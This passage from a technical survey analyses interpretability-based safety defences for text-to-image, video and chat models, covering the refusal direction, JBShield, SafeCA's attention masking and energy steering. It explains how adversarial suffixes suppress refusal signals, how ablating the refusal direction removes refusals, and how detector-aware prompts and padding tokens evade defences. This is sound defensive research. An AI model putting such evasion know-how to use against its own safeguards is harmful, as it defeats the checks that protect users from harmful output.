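| Unsafe prompts in the mixture | Concept | Top heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual synonyms | Violence | 96 | 19 |
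| Visual synonyms | Nudity | 100 | 9 |
| Explicit prompts | Violence | 100 | 56 |
| Explicit prompts | Nudity | 100 | 63 |

High counts for the top heads on visual synonyms are expected, because the regression selected these heads for their response to such prompts. The explicit prompts are a better test, since the regression did not use them. The random heads also seem to do fairly well on these, but that may be due to chance. The study had 300 explicit prompts per concept and 200 harmless ones, and if the mixture contained all of them, an uninformative head would score about 60.

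Huang and colleagues' attention maps are consistent with the counts. The top heads attend to the parts of the image with blood or bare skin, and the random heads attend to the background. The important heads are in different positions in other models, so the procedure has to be repeated for each model. On FLUX.1-dev, it again identified a small group of heads.

### Language models: the refusal direction

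Chat models have a safety measure of their own, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Early work on their activations concentrated on this refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the fixed tokens that follow an instruction, just before the model starts its answer. For each layer and token position they subtracted one average from the other:

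$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \ -\ \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x$$

This gave many candidate vectors. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on another 32 instructions of each kind while changing little else in the model's behaviour. Its direction is called the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues tested it by changing the models' activations. When they added $r$, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the part of every activation that lies along $r$, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The removal had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 1.4 points.

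They then looked at how a jailbreak affects this direction in one model with 1.8 billion parameters, using one adversarial suffix, a string appended to a request to prevent refusal. They ran 128 harmful instructions unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unaltered instructions and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests, and the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

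This is a problem for the simplest form of the premise, because the jailbreak removed the pattern that a defender might look for. A detector based only on the refusal direction would have passed these prompts as harmless. The premise can still hold if the activations represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, reports that Zhao and colleagues showed this separation in 2025. They found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and harm could remain visible in the activations even when a jailbreak had suppressed refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already acknowledged that their refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

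A single refusal direction now looks like a simplification. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along the different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a common core shared by the kinds of refusal, with additional features that shape the style of each. One direction may therefore be enough for a defender to control whether the model refuses, even if it misses some of the detail.

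### JBShield: one direction for harm, another for the disguise

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use one direction for the harmful content of a prompt and another for its jailbreak form. They pair harmful prompts at random with benign ones and subtract the benign prompt's last-token activations from the harmful prompt's. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a method that finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and call the strongest direction in these differences the toxic concept, $v_t$. The same procedure on jailbreak prompts minus openly harmful prompts gives the jailbreak concept, $v_j$. Each direction comes from the layer where the two groups of prompts being compared are least alike.

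For a new prompt with last-token activation $e_x$, the detector computes two scores:

$$s_t = \cos(e_x - \bar{e}_{\text{benign}},\ v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(e_x - \bar{e}_{\text{harmful}},\ v_j)$$

The $\bar{e}$ terms are average activations for benign and for openly harmful prompts, each taken at the layer its score uses. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. An openly harmful request should have a high $s_t$ but a low $s_j$, and the model will probably refuse it anyway. A harmless role-play story might have a high $s_j$, but its low $s_t$ should keep the detector from flagging it. After flagging a prompt, JBShield strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept in the activations.

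Zhang and colleagues interpreted each direction by finding the vocabulary words that align best with it. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the toxic concept for openly harmful prompts matched "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak concept matched "sure" for several attacks, "character" for a role-play attack and "decode" for an encoded one. They conclude that the model still detects harmful content inside a jailbreak, but that the jailbreak adds something that outweighs this signal.

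The top words only partly support this. The toxic concept computed from jailbreak prompts had "caution" among its top words for four of the nine attack types. Three others produced an apology such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", and two produced neither. One of those two gave mostly fragments with no clear meaning, yet the detector still classified almost all prompts of that type correctly. A direction can therefore separate prompts without representing anything a person would recognise as harm.

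### Testing whether the pattern causes the harm

A head that responds to blood may only be detecting blood that other heads have already added to the image. The late convergence in AEGIS makes this a real possibility, because a rough version of the scene is already in the image by the middle of the run, and that alone could make a head's activation resemble the anchor's. Neither ranking heads by their response nor finding a high separability ratio can rule this out.

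An intervention can test whether a component causes harmful content. The experimenter keeps the prompt and the starting noise fixed and suppresses only the suspected component. If the component causes the harm, the harmful content should disappear while the rest of the picture stays recognisable, and an equally large change to random components should not have the same effect. Adding the component's activity to a harmless run should produce the harmful content. Arditi and colleagues tested both suppression and addition, so their evidence about refusal is stronger than a comparison of averages.

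Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, did something similar for concepts in Stable Diffusion. In each cross-attention head, two learned matrices, one for the values and one for the output, combine into a single matrix $W$ that turns encoded words into image features. They used SVD to split $W$ into components $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, where $u_i$ is a direction in the encoded text, $v_i$ the direction it produces in the image features, and $\sigma_i$ the strength of the link. To find the components for a concept, they compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and selected the components whose output changed most. They then scaled this set $C$ by a factor $\alpha$:

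$$W \leftarrow W + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in C} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the components, setting it to 1 leaves them unchanged, and a higher value strengthens them. Removing the top 15–20% of components for nudity gave clothed figures or empty scenes, though removing more than 30% could damage the whole image. Bae and colleagues also kept only the components for one concept and set the rest to zero. The nudity components still produced complete human figures, while the components for an artist's style produced the style's patterns without the scene.

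This is good evidence that the components help to produce the concept, but the selection appears to be incomplete. Removing the top 20% from Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the attack success rate for nudity from 25.03% to 4.24% on I2P, but only from 97.89% to 41.05% on one version of Ring-A-Bell's optimised prompts. Many of those optimised prompts evidently produce the concept through components that ordinary prompts had not revealed.

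The AEGIS defence is a partial causal test. Pushing the selected heads away from the anchor removed most harmful images and left ordinary captions largely intact, whereas intervening on random heads ruined the pictures. A stricter test would copy the selected heads' vectors from a run on spilled red paint into a run on spilled blue paint with the same starting noise. If something like blood appeared in the second image, that would show that the selected heads carry that content. For SafeCA, masking randomly chosen blocks equally strongly, and making a comparable change to self-attention, would show whether the effect depends on the cross-attention blocks it selects.

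### Prompts that nobody has collected yet

Even a causal component is of limited use if the next jailbreak does not activate it. Separation on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that it will, partly because separation is easy to find in a space with many dimensions. If each point has at least 255 coordinates, a flat boundary can divide 256 points in almost any arrangement into any two groups, even random ones, and activations often have thousands of coordinates. A high separability ratio is less likely to occur by chance than a boundary, but it also describes only the prompts in the sample. The regression in AEGIS has few training examples for its size. With 50 denoising steps, using just three layers gives it more inputs than its 120 training prompts.

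The remedy is to test on prompts that were not used in the selection, preferably from a different kind of attack. Huang and colleagues report some evidence of this kind. At the most important head for violence, explicit prompts and optimised attack prompts were about as similar to the anchor as the visual synonyms were, while harmless prompts had low similarity to it. This is encouraging, but the harmless prompts were again simple descriptions, and the comparison covers only one head.

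Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five models and nine attack types and found an average detection accuracy of 0.95. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same attack types used for calibration. The number of calibration prompts could also matter a great deal. For one attack on Mistral-7B, accuracy was 0.55 with 10 prompts, hardly better than guessing, and 0.84 with 30. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that the layer and direction for the jailbreak concept are specific to each attack family, so the detector relies on the defender knowing which kind of attack to expect. They also found that the separation did not hold for prompts written with knowledge of the detector.

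## How do attention masking and energy normalisation work?

Attention masking weakens or removes the influence of chosen tokens in attention. Energy normalisation keeps the size of attention responses within a range measured on harmless prompts. SafeCA, the video defence by Liang and colleagues, combines the two and uses a soft mask, which behaves quite differently from a hard one.

### Hard and soft masks

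A hard mask removes a token from attention completely. Programmers usually do this by adding a matrix $m$ to the scores before softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + m\right)V$$

An entry of 0 in $m$ leaves a token's score unchanged, while an entry of $-\infty$ gives the token a weight of $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so softmax divides all the weight among the other tokens. Many transformers use such masks to hide padding, the filler tokens that bring a short prompt up to a fixed length. *SAFE-DiT* (2026), a method for speeding up image generators, removes some redundant masks but keeps those for text padding, because dropping them would change which keys are included in attention.

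A soft mask reduces a token's attention weight without removing the token. If the token's entry in $m$ is $\ln c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, softmax multiplies the token's exponential by $c$ before dividing by the total. In the earlier example with the tokens "spilled", "red" and "paint", "red" had a scaled score of 2 and a weight of 0.665. With $c = 0.5$, its weight falls to 0.50. A hard mask sets it to 0 and raises "spilled" from 0.245 to 0.73 and "paint" from 0.090 to 0.27.

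Soft scaling of single words began as an editing tool. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) let users make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy by multiplying the attention weights of "fluffy" by a number between −2 and 2. The scaling comes after softmax and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the weights no longer sum to 1. Halving the weight of "red" this way would give it 0.33 and leave "spilled" at 0.245.

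A defence also needs a rule for choosing what to mask, and that rule can be hard or soft too. *ScaleErasure* (2026) scores each token of the image for its connection with an unsafe concept and intervenes only on tokens above a threshold. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, to mark the parts of an image that respond to a harmful concept:

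$$M = \text{sigmoid}\big(\alpha(A - \beta)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the attention at one location, $\beta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ is the steepness. Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Locations with attention of 0.49 and 0.51 then get mask values of about 0.48 and 0.52, whereas a hard threshold would ignore the first and fully select the second. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) likewise scales down the attention scores tied to an unsafe region instead of deleting the region's tokens.

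Removing a word from an encoded prompt may not remove its meaning. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) studied the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion tends to draw a man with glasses. The glasses remained when they set the encoded word "glasses" to zero, and also when they zeroed only the end-of-text tokens, which Stable Diffusion also uses as padding. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed the rest of the picture in unexpected ways.

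Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, found the same spread of meaning with an unsafe prompt that asked for a photo of a woman or man without clothes. When they set the attention maps of all the end-of-text tokens to zero, the model drew a clothed person. Leaving just one or two of those tokens active brought the nudity back. According to *STEDiff* (2026), earlier studies found the padding too entangled for anyone to manipulate a single concept in isolation.

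A defence that scales down only the suspicious word may therefore leave its meaning in the padding. SafeCA could do better, because it can scale any token that responds abnormally, including padding. But if sixty padding tokens each carry a small share of the meaning, none may respond abnormally enough to be scaled down. The findings about padding come from image generators that encode the prompt with CLIP. *Open-Sora* (2024), the report on one of the video models Liang and colleagues tested, describes a different text encoder, T5, so the meaning may spread differently in that model.

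### What SafeCA treats as normal

SafeCA compares each new prompt with a clean reference. Liang and colleagues build this reference by running harmless prompts through the model and recording cross-attention during the first 60 denoising steps, in the 16 blocks where jailbreak and clean prompts had differed most. Their plots reach step 99, so 60 steps is probably a little over half of a run.

The separability study showed that the two groups of prompts are furthest apart at the end of the run, and Huang and colleagues found that visual synonyms are hard to recognise in early steps. Liang and colleagues still start early, to stop a deviation before later steps amplify it. In their tests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell as they included more steps and levelled off at around 60 steps. The ASR was lowest with about 16 blocks, and roughly 64 clean prompts were enough for a stable reference.

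For each chosen step and block, they store the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the clean responses, the main directions in which those responses vary, and a threshold $\tau$. The threshold is a high quantile of the clean prompts' deviations. If it is the 85% quantile, for example, about 15% of clean responses lie above it by construction.

Liang and colleagues do not define the response clearly. When they build the reference, they average the attention output over all positions in the video:

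$$f = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}V_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that video position $i$ gives to prompt token $j$, $V_j$ is the token's value, and $N_q$ is the number of positions. The sum over $j$ merges all the tokens, so $f$ has one entry per feature. The defence then compares a quantity $a$ with the mean and variance of $f$ to derive a separate scaling factor for each token, but $f$ doesn't contain the per-token information this requires.

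The most natural repair is to take $a_j$ as the average attention that token $j$ receives, with the clean statistics computed in the same way:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{i} A_{ij}$$

This gives one positive number per token, which also suits the energy normalisation because it divides by $a$. If $a$ were a feature, a harmless response could be negative even when the whole normal range around the clean mean was positive. The division would then give a negative factor, which SafeCA would replace with the lowest factor it allows. The calculations below use the average-attention reading, although SafeCA's code may do something else.

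### From a response to a scaling factor

SafeCA multiplies the key and the value of each prompt token by the same number $G_j$:

$$\tilde{K}_j = G_j K_j, \qquad \tilde{V}_j = G_j V_j$$

The attention mask supplies the largest part of $G_j$. It first expresses the response as a number of standard deviations above the clean mean, then applies an exponential decay to any excess over the threshold:

$$z_j = \frac{a_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad G_j^{\text{mask}} = \exp\big(-\gamma\,[z_j - \tau]_+\big)$$

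The brackets $[\;]_+$ turn negative numbers into 0, so a response below the threshold gets a factor of 1. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Liang and colleagues set the strength $\gamma$ to 0.7, so each additional standard deviation above the threshold roughly halves the factor.

Energy normalisation limits the response to a band around the clean mean:

$$\tilde{a}_j = \text{clip}\big(a_j,\ \mu - k\sigma,\ \mu + k\sigma\big), \qquad G_j^{\text{energy}} = \frac{\tilde{a}_j}{a_j + \epsilon}$$

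The clip function leaves a number inside the band unchanged and moves a number outside it to the nearest edge. The factor is the ratio of the clipped response to the original one, so it drops below 1 when the response is above the band. The experiments use $k = 0.2$, which makes the band very narrow.

The semantic adapter looks at the response as a whole and measures its deviation $d$ from the clean responses. If $d$ exceeds the threshold, the adapter applies

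$$G^{\text{adapter}} = 1 - \eta\, S(d - \tau)$$

where $S$ is a smooth function and $\eta$ is 0.05. If $S$ is the usual sigmoid, the factor always lies between 0.95 and 1. Liang and colleagues describe the adapter as redirecting abnormal meaning, but the formula can only shrink keys and values by a few per cent. It cannot turn them in another direction.

The threshold in this formula is also puzzling, because Liang and colleagues use the same $\tau$ for $d$ and for the deviation of a single response. If $d$ combined the deviations of 64 independent features in the standard way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, it would be about 8 for a typical harmless prompt. A threshold near 1 would then leave the adapter on for almost every prompt.

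The three factors multiply, and limits apply to the product:

$$G_j = \text{clip}\big(G_j^{\text{mask}} \cdot G_j^{\text{energy}} \cdot G^{\text{adapter}},\ s_{\min},\ 1\big)$$

The floor $s_{\min}$ is 0.001, so SafeCA never removes a token completely. The upper limit of 1 prevents amplification, which could otherwise occur because a response below the band has an energy factor above 1.

### A worked example

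Suppose the clean responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.02. Their 85% quantile then lies 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, so $\tau = 1.04$. The band runs from 0.096 to 0.104. The responses and results in this table are an illustrative calculation from the formulas and do not come from Liang and colleagues. They leave out the adapter, which would change them by at most 5%.

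| Response | Standard deviations from mean | Mask factor | Energy factor | Product after limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

For the response of 0.20, the excess over the threshold is 5 − 1.04 = 3.96, which gives a mask of $e^{-0.7 \times 3.96}$, or about 0.06. The energy factor is 0.104/0.20 = 0.52, which alone would bring the response back to 0.104, the edge of the band. The mask then reduces it to far below anything seen on clean prompts. The floor applies only once a response reaches about 0.29.

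The response of 0.12 could easily come from a harmless prompt, yet it is still reduced by 13%. On the same assumption of a normal distribution, about 42% of clean responses lie above the band and are reduced, and only 16% lie inside it. Energy normalisation therefore reduces a large share of ordinary attention, usually by a modest amount, while the mask suppresses suspicious tokens much more strongly.

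The average-attention reading implies that SafeCA would suppress harmless tokens in short prompts. Attention weights sum to 1, so if the model masks the padding, each token receives 0.10 on average in a ten-token prompt and 0.20 in a five-token prompt. At 0.20, the table would cut the tokens of a harmless prompt to 3%. The formulas don't correct for length. If SafeCA works as well on short prompts as on long ones, then probably either the real $a$ differs from this reading or the clean reference allows for length.

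### What scaling keys and values does

Halving a token's value weakens only that token's contribution. Scaling its key shifts the attention weights, in a direction that depends on the sign of the score. Halving the key halves the score, so a score of 2 falls to 1 and the token loses weight, while a score of −3 rises to −1.5 and the token gains weight.

Because SafeCA scales both, a moderate factor can increase a flagged token's contribution. Suppose the token has a score of −3 at some position in the video, where "spilled" has a score of 1 and "paint" has 0. Its weight there is about 0.013. A factor of 0.5 changes the score to −1.5, which raises the weight to 0.057. The factor also halves the value, so the token now contributes 0.028 of its original value, twice as much as before. A factor of 0.03 reduces the contribution to 0.006. Strong suppression therefore works at such positions, but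 mild suppression can make a word affect parts of the picture that it had barely influenced. Scaling only the values would avoid this problem.

A strongly suppressed token also keeps some weight. If "red" in the earlier example gets a factor of 0.03, its score falls from 2 to 0.06, which still gives it 22% of the attention. Its value is now close to zero, so this 22% carries almost no information, and the output at that position is smaller, at about (0.99, 0.45) compared with (1.27, 0.54) under a hard mask. A factor of 0 has the same effect at that layer as setting the encoded word to zero, as Li and colleagues did with "glasses".

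The position of the scaling step also matters. *Open-Sora* describes separate cross-attention between video and text, which fits SafeCA's formulas. It also describes a step that normalises queries and keys. If SafeCA scaled a key before that step, the normalisation would restore the key's length, and only the scaled value would have any effect. Scaling the key after normalisation avoids this.

The formulas for SafeCA cover only separate cross-attention, so it is unclear how the method applies to CogVideo. *CogVideoX* (2024), which Liang and colleagues cite for this model, describes text and video joined in one sequence at the input. The scaling could act on the text tokens' keys and values inside the joint attention. But text tokens there also attend to one another, so scaling them would change how the prompt's representation develops from layer to layer, which does not happen in separate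 cross-attention. The same question arises for *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), which moved to a design like that of FLUX.1, with double-stream and single-stream blocks.

### Results against five sets of attacks

Liang and colleagues tested SafeCA on the prompts in T2VSafetyBench and on prompts from four attack methods. One of these methods, T2V-OptJail, searches for wordings that jailbreak video models. The team adapted the other three, SneakyPrompt, AutoDAN and DACA, to video. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, as scored automatically and by human raters.

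| Attack prompts | No defence | SafeCA | No defence, human | SafeCA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 54.29 | 23.93 | 47.78 | 21.06 |
| SneakyPrompt | 57.14 | 18.33 | 50.28 | 16.13 |
| AutoDAN | 61.07 | 20.46 | 53.74 | 18.99 |
| DACA | 25.56 | 9.51 | 22.49 | 8.37 |
| T2V-OptJail | 59.29 | 24.33 | 52.17 | 21.41 |

SafeCA cut successful attacks by 56% to 68% under automatic scoring, and by similar amounts under human rating. It still let through roughly one attack in five in most rows. The rate for DACA is low largely because that attack is weak. Even without a defence, it succeeded less than half as often as the unmodified T2VSafetyBench prompts. The remaining failures are most common for pornography and violence.

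On the SafeWatch prompts, the ASR fell from 28.33% to 13.33% without any new calibration. This is a useful check, but SafeWatch was not entirely new to the method. The separability study, which guided the choice of blocks, drew its 128 jailbreak prompts from the same two collections that Liang and colleagues used for testing. Prompts from a third collection would be a stronger test.

The reduction of "about 20%" in the SafeCA paper's abstract is relative to *T2VShield* (2025), not an undefended model. T2VShield is an earlier defence with the same first author, which has a language model rewrite risky prompts and then inspects the finished video. Results for Open-Sora and CogVideo show how the figure arises. They also include SAFREE, which moves encoded prompts away from harmful meanings, and VideoEraser, which adjusts the encoded prompt and the starting noise to erase a concept.

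| Defence | Open-Sora | Open-Sora, human | CogVideo | CogVideo, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.32 | 51.31 | 62.14 | 60.41 |
| SAFREE | 38.15 | 34.51 | 36.51 | 32.16 |
| VideoEraser | 41.56 | 37.86 | 31.14 | 29.11 |
| T2VShield | 29.53 | 32.51 | 34.29 | 39.17 |
| SafeCA | 23.41 | 25.79 | 27.56 | 33.41 |

With SafeCA, the attack success rate (ASR) on Open-Sora is 6.12 percentage points lower than with T2VShield, a relative reduction of 20.7%. On CogVideo it is 6.73 points lower, a relative reduction of 19.6%. Compared with no defence, SafeCA cut the ASR by 55% on Open-Sora and 56% on CogVideo, so the headline comparison with T2VShield understates its total effect.

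It also makes SafeCA's lead over rival defences look more uniform than it is. SafeCA has the best results on Open-Sora by both automatic scoring and human ratings. On CogVideo, it beats the best rival by automatic scoring, VideoEraser, by 3.58 points, or 11%, but human raters put it behind both VideoEraser and SAFREE.

Absolute rates also vary between experiments. *T2VShield* reports an ASR of 55.6% for undefended CogVideoX on 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, while Liang and colleagues report 62.14% for undefended CogVideo on the same benchmark. Differences in the model version, prompt sample or scorer could all contribute to the gap.

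### What each part adds

Liang and colleagues added the parts of SafeCA one at a time to see which ones matter. The safety figures are attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, on T2VSafetyBench, and the other columns show results on harmless prompts.

| Active parts | ASR | Human ASR | $D_{\text{semantic}}$ (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Temporal LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
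| None | 54.29 | 47.78 | 0 | 1 | 0.0605 |
| Mask | 34.72 | 30.55 | 0.0179 | 0.3312 | 0.0668 |
| Mask and energy normalisation | 27.81 | 24.47 | 0.0224 | 0.3375 | 0.0629 |
| Mask, energy normalisation and adapter | 23.93 | 21.06 | 0.0316 | 0.3449 | 0.0585 |

The mask accounts for 19.6 points of the total 30.4-point reduction, energy normalisation for 6.9 and the adapter for 3.9. These shares depend on the order in which the parts were tested. Energy normalisation and the mask shrink many of the same tokens, so normalisation might have produced a much larger reduction if Liang and colleagues had tested it alone. Testing every combination of the parts would show whether it does.

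The sample size makes the smaller effects uncertain. If each rate comes from one run on 280 prompts and the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring rows is about 4 points. The mask's effect is nearly five times that, but the adapter's is about as large as the error and could be chance. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would make smaller differences easier to detect. Some of the percentages, such as 34.72, do not match a whole number of prompts out of 280, so they may be averages over several runs, which would also reduce the error.

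The adapter's gain is surprising because its formula allows a change of only about 5%. Either attention in these models is very sensitive to small changes, the adapter as implemented does more than the formula describes, or the gain is partly noise.

Liang and colleagues write that the adapter restores usefulness and improves all the measures on clean prompts. Their own figures contradict this for $D_{\text{semantic}}$, which they describe as "reduced to 0.0316". It was 0.0179 with the mask alone and 0.0224 just before they added the adapter, so it rises with each added part. The formulas suggest this rise, because each added factor mostly shrinks keys and values further and moves the video away from the original.

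The adapter improves SSIM and temporal LPIPS, but it raises SSIM by only 0.0074, after the mask alone had lowered it from 1 to 0.33. That drop is consistent with a threshold that about 15% of harmless responses exceed. SafeCA therefore noticeably alters harmless videos, though not necessarily for the worse.

### Energy as a penalty

"Energy" in SafeCA means the size of an attention response. Research on image generators more often uses the word for a function that assigns a number to a whole image, with high numbers for images that the sampler should avoid. Energy guidance of this kind works very differently. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, give a recent safety example. They aim to sample from the distribution

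$$p_{\text{safe}}(x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,\exp\big(-\lambda E(x)\big), \qquad E(x) = \log p(y^{*} \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $y^{*}$ the forbidden concept and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Substituting the energy gives $\exp(-\lambda E) = p(y^{*} \mid x)^{-\lambda}$, so an image becomes less likely the more clearly it contains the concept. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight of an image that has a 1% probability of containing nudity is multiplied by 100, and that of an image with a 90% probability by 1.1.

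The model cannot draw from this distribution directly, so Tan and colleagues approximate it during denoising. At each step they estimate what the finished image would look like by subtracting the predicted noise from the current state $z_t$:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta}{\alpha_t}$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from the noise schedule and give the amounts of image and noise at step $t$. A decoder turns the estimate into a picture, and a separate vision model estimates the probability that the picture contains the concept. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the method adds fresh noise and then changes the state in the direction that lowers the probability fastest. It finds that direction by calculating a gradient backwards through the vision model and the decoder.

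Tan and colleagues used two judges. CLIP compares the picture with 17 words related to nudity and with a list of everyday objects. InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, answers a yes-or-no question about nudity. Both judges assess the emerging picture and ignore the prompt, so they can still catch a harmlessly worded request for a harmful image. SafeCA has no such judge and reacts to unusual attention regardless of what the picture shows.

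On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP guidance lowered the ASR for nudity on the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 95.2% to 15.5%, and InternVL2 guidance lowered it to 11.5%. On Ring-A-Bell, the ASR fell from 74.7% to 10.1% with CLIP and 1.3% with InternVL2. NudeNet scored the images but was not used for guidance, so the result is less circular than if the same model had done both. On ordinary captions, FID rose only slightly, from 20.50 to 20.73 with CLIP and 21.11 with InternVL2.

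The method transferred less smoothly to Stable Diffusion 3. With CLIP as the judge, the ASR on MMA-Diffusion fell from 63.9% to 13.7%, but FID on ordinary captions nearly doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26, which Tan and colleagues understate as "slightly degraded". The higher FID means that the images as a set looked less like real photographs, though they still roughly matched their captions, as the CLIP score fell only from 32.01 to 31.26. They also noticed that their steering sometimes adds fine, artificial texture, and they suspect that it pushes the state off the path that the model learned to follow.

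## How else can attention be altered in image generators?

SafeCA scales a suspicious word's key and value. This is easy in a U-Net, where the encoded prompt stays fixed and the word affects the image only through cross-attention. Earlier methods such as Forget-Me-Not (2024) also removed concepts through cross-attention, but according to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, such methods transfer poorly to joint attention.

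### Why prompt tokens are a poor target in joint attention

In FLUX.1, a text token's activation changes from block to block as it takes in information from other words and from the image. Suppose "paint" gives 30% of its attention to "red" in the first block. A mask on "red" that starts in the second block hides the "red" token, but not the part of its meaning that "paint" now carries. More information leaks through the image patches, because once a few of them have taken up something from the prompt, they pass it to one another without further input from the text.

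*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* measured attention between groups of tokens, averaging the weights over 10 prompts. In FLUX.1-dev, the image attended strongly to the text only in about the first three denoising steps, mostly in the single-stream blocks. After that, image patches attended mainly to one another, so a prompt mask that started at step 10 would block little attention to the text.

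These averages are per pair of tokens, which makes the text look more dominant than it is. With 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, as in Stable Diffusion 3, a patch that gives each text token twice as much attention as it gives each image token gives the text only 14% of its total attention. The change in these averages over time is therefore better evidence than their level at any one step.

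When the researchers disturbed one middle block, later blocks compensated and the image still matched the prompt, but bypassing all the middle blocks at once ruined the match. This suggests that a mask in only one or two blocks may achieve very little, though the evidence is a handful of example images.

In image editing, harmful content can enter through a reference picture instead of the prompt. FLUX.1-kontext, the editing version of the model, places the reference picture's tokens in the same sequence as those of the text and the new image. A user can upload a nude photograph and ask for a necklace, and the instruction will contain no harmful word to mask. In this model, the reference picture continued to influence the new image through most of the run.

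### Correcting whole attention maps

Introspective Attention Modulation, which Azam and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the attention weights themselves and does not single out any token beforehand. An attention map is the table of weights that one head computes at one step. At every denoising step the method runs the network, records all the maps $\Phi_t$, searches for a safer set $\varphi$, and runs the network again with the new maps in place. The search minimises this loss:

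$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = \sum_{\ell,h}\lVert \varphi^{(\ell,h)} - \Phi_t^{\text{safe}(\ell,h)} \rVert_F^2 \ +\ \lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\langle \varphi^{(\ell,h)}, W_{\text{unsafe}}^{(\ell,h)}\rangle \ +\ \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{\ell,h}\text{KL}\big(\varphi^{(\ell,h)} \,\Vert\, \Phi_t^{(\ell,h)}\big)$$

The sums run over layers $\ell$ and heads $h$. The coherence term, on the left, is the squared distance between the new maps and a "safe reference" $\Phi_t^{\text{safe}}$. The safety penalty multiplies each attention weight by a learned number in $W_{\text{unsafe}}$ and adds up the results. Azam and colleagues learn these numbers from attention maps of safe and unsafe examples, using a sparse logistic regression much like the Lasso in AEGIS. The closeness term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the new maps near the ones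 the model computed.

The search starts from $\Phi_t$ and repeats the following update five times, with $\lambda = 1.5$:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \Pi\Big[\varphi - 0.1\,\nabla_\varphi\big(\text{coherence} + \lambda\cdot\text{safety}\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\varphi$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the maps in the opposite direction. The update omits the closeness term, so $\eta$ has no direct effect. Azam and colleagues instead rely on the starting point and the small steps to keep $\varphi$ near $\Phi_t$.

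The operation $\Pi$ makes the weights in each row sum to 1 again. The paper specifies softmax for this, which cannot be right if it acts on the weights. Softmax turns a row of (0.9, 0.1, 0) into about (0.54, 0.24, 0.22) even when the gradient is zero, and with thousands of tokens it would make the row almost uniform. The code presumably applies the update to the scores before softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying each weight by $e^{-0.1\,\times\,\text{gradient}}$ and rescaling the row.

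In an invented example, one image patch gives attention weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to three tokens, the safe reference is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the learned penalty is 2 for the first token and 0 for the others. The first such update lowers the first token's weight from 0.70 to 0.60. After five updates, the weights are about (0.25, 0.47, 0.27).

The introspection ratio describes how far the maps have moved towards the reference:

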